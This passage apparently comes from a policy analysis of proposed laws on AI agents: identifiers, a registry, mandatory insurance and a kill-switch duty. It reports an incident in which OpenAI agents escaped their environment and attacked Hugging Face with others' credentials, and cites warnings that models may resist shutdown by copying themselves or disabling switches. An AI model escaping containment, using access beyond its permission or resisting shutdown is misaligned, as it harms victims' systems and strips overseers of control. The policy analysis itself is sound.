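| Public register | Buyers cannot tell which agents meet a security standard | Vetting, repeated when an agent changes | Agent providers, especially small ones |
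| Mandatory insurance | A liable company may be unable to pay | Premiums and administration | Deployers or providers, depending on the law |
| Duty to be able to stop an agent | A company may have no working way to shut its system down | Engineering, staff on call and interrupted services | Model developers, and customers during a shutdown |

Identifiers for agents would supply information that is often missing. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) also reports a survey by the company in which only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has a commercial interest in such findings, but the disclosure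 rate is so low that even with a large error, most sessions would still lack verified disclosure.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Identifiers would probably not have revealed who was attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents used credentials and accounts belonging to others, and an agent that has escaped its environment need not present its own identifier. Identifiers would help more with ordinary agents that visit shops and portals. Agent providers may resist them, because some website owners would use them to block agents. To protect privacy,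 an identifier should name the company behind the agent rather than the customer.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which concerns agents that act for consumers, includes a public registry. *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Warner wants this federal registry to list trusted agents, and that he wants agents to operate like fiduciaries. Software cannot owe loyalty, but a statute could do what the ordinary law of agency cannot and require the software's provider to design it to serve the customer's interests.

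The register itself is harder to justify. An entry would describe the agent as it was when checked, and a new model or tool could make it out of date the next day. Vetting would also cost a start-up proportionately more than a large company, although the *AI AGENT Act* (2026) summary from Senator Mark Warner's office presents the bill as a way to stop a few major players dominating the market. Neither the insurer's claims agent nor OpenAI's unreleased research model would obviously belong in a register of consumer agents.

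**Mandatory insurance** would ensure that money was available, but liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable. Where victims have to prove negligence, they would still receive nothing if nobody had been careless, unless insurance was combined with strict liability or a no-fault scheme. The think tank interface points to the UK's rules for self-driving cars, which move liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous. Another UK statute, from 2018, makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever else is liable.

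The cost would depend on which agents the law covered. If an agent that might wipe a supplier's records had an expected loss of 2,400 euros a year, an insurer that spends 60% of its premiums on claims would charge 4,000 euros to cover it. A dental practice's agent that only books appointments might have an expected loss of five euros, and the paperwork would cost far more than that. A sensible law would cover only agents that can seriously damage outsiders' systems or property.

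Even then, insurers would struggle to set premiums. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that tort liability no longer works as intended if nobody can foresee what may go wrong with AI. Lior also warns, in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that there is not always evidence linking a human decision to the harm. Insurers are already excluding AI from ordinary policies, so a premature mandate could require companies to buy cover that nobody sells.

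The AI Kill Switch Act would create **a duty to be able to stop an agent**. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order leading companies to stop or slow a dangerous model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The Examiner article gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation, but an article on the website of Lieu's office gives it as $20 million per day.

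Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models may resist shutdown by copying themselves or disabling the switch. A more ordinary problem is that a developer cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that customers run on their own machines. A switch also doesn't help if nobody uses it, as when OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

The bill's less prominent provisions may therefore matter more. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, they would require companies to report certain incidents to the department and preserve technical records, including the model itself. Those duties would give investigators evidence that a victim cannot obtain alone.

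Shutting down a whole model is also too broad a remedy for most incidents. If the department stopped the model behind the claims agent, every other customer of that model would lose it too, including companies whose agents had caused no harm. Usually the deployer would only need to revoke one agent's keys. Requiring deployers to be able to do that would cost little, and the requirement could apply to any company whose agent can pay money, delete records or log in to other people's systems. The insurer would still need enough trained staff to process claims by hand until the agent was safe to restart.
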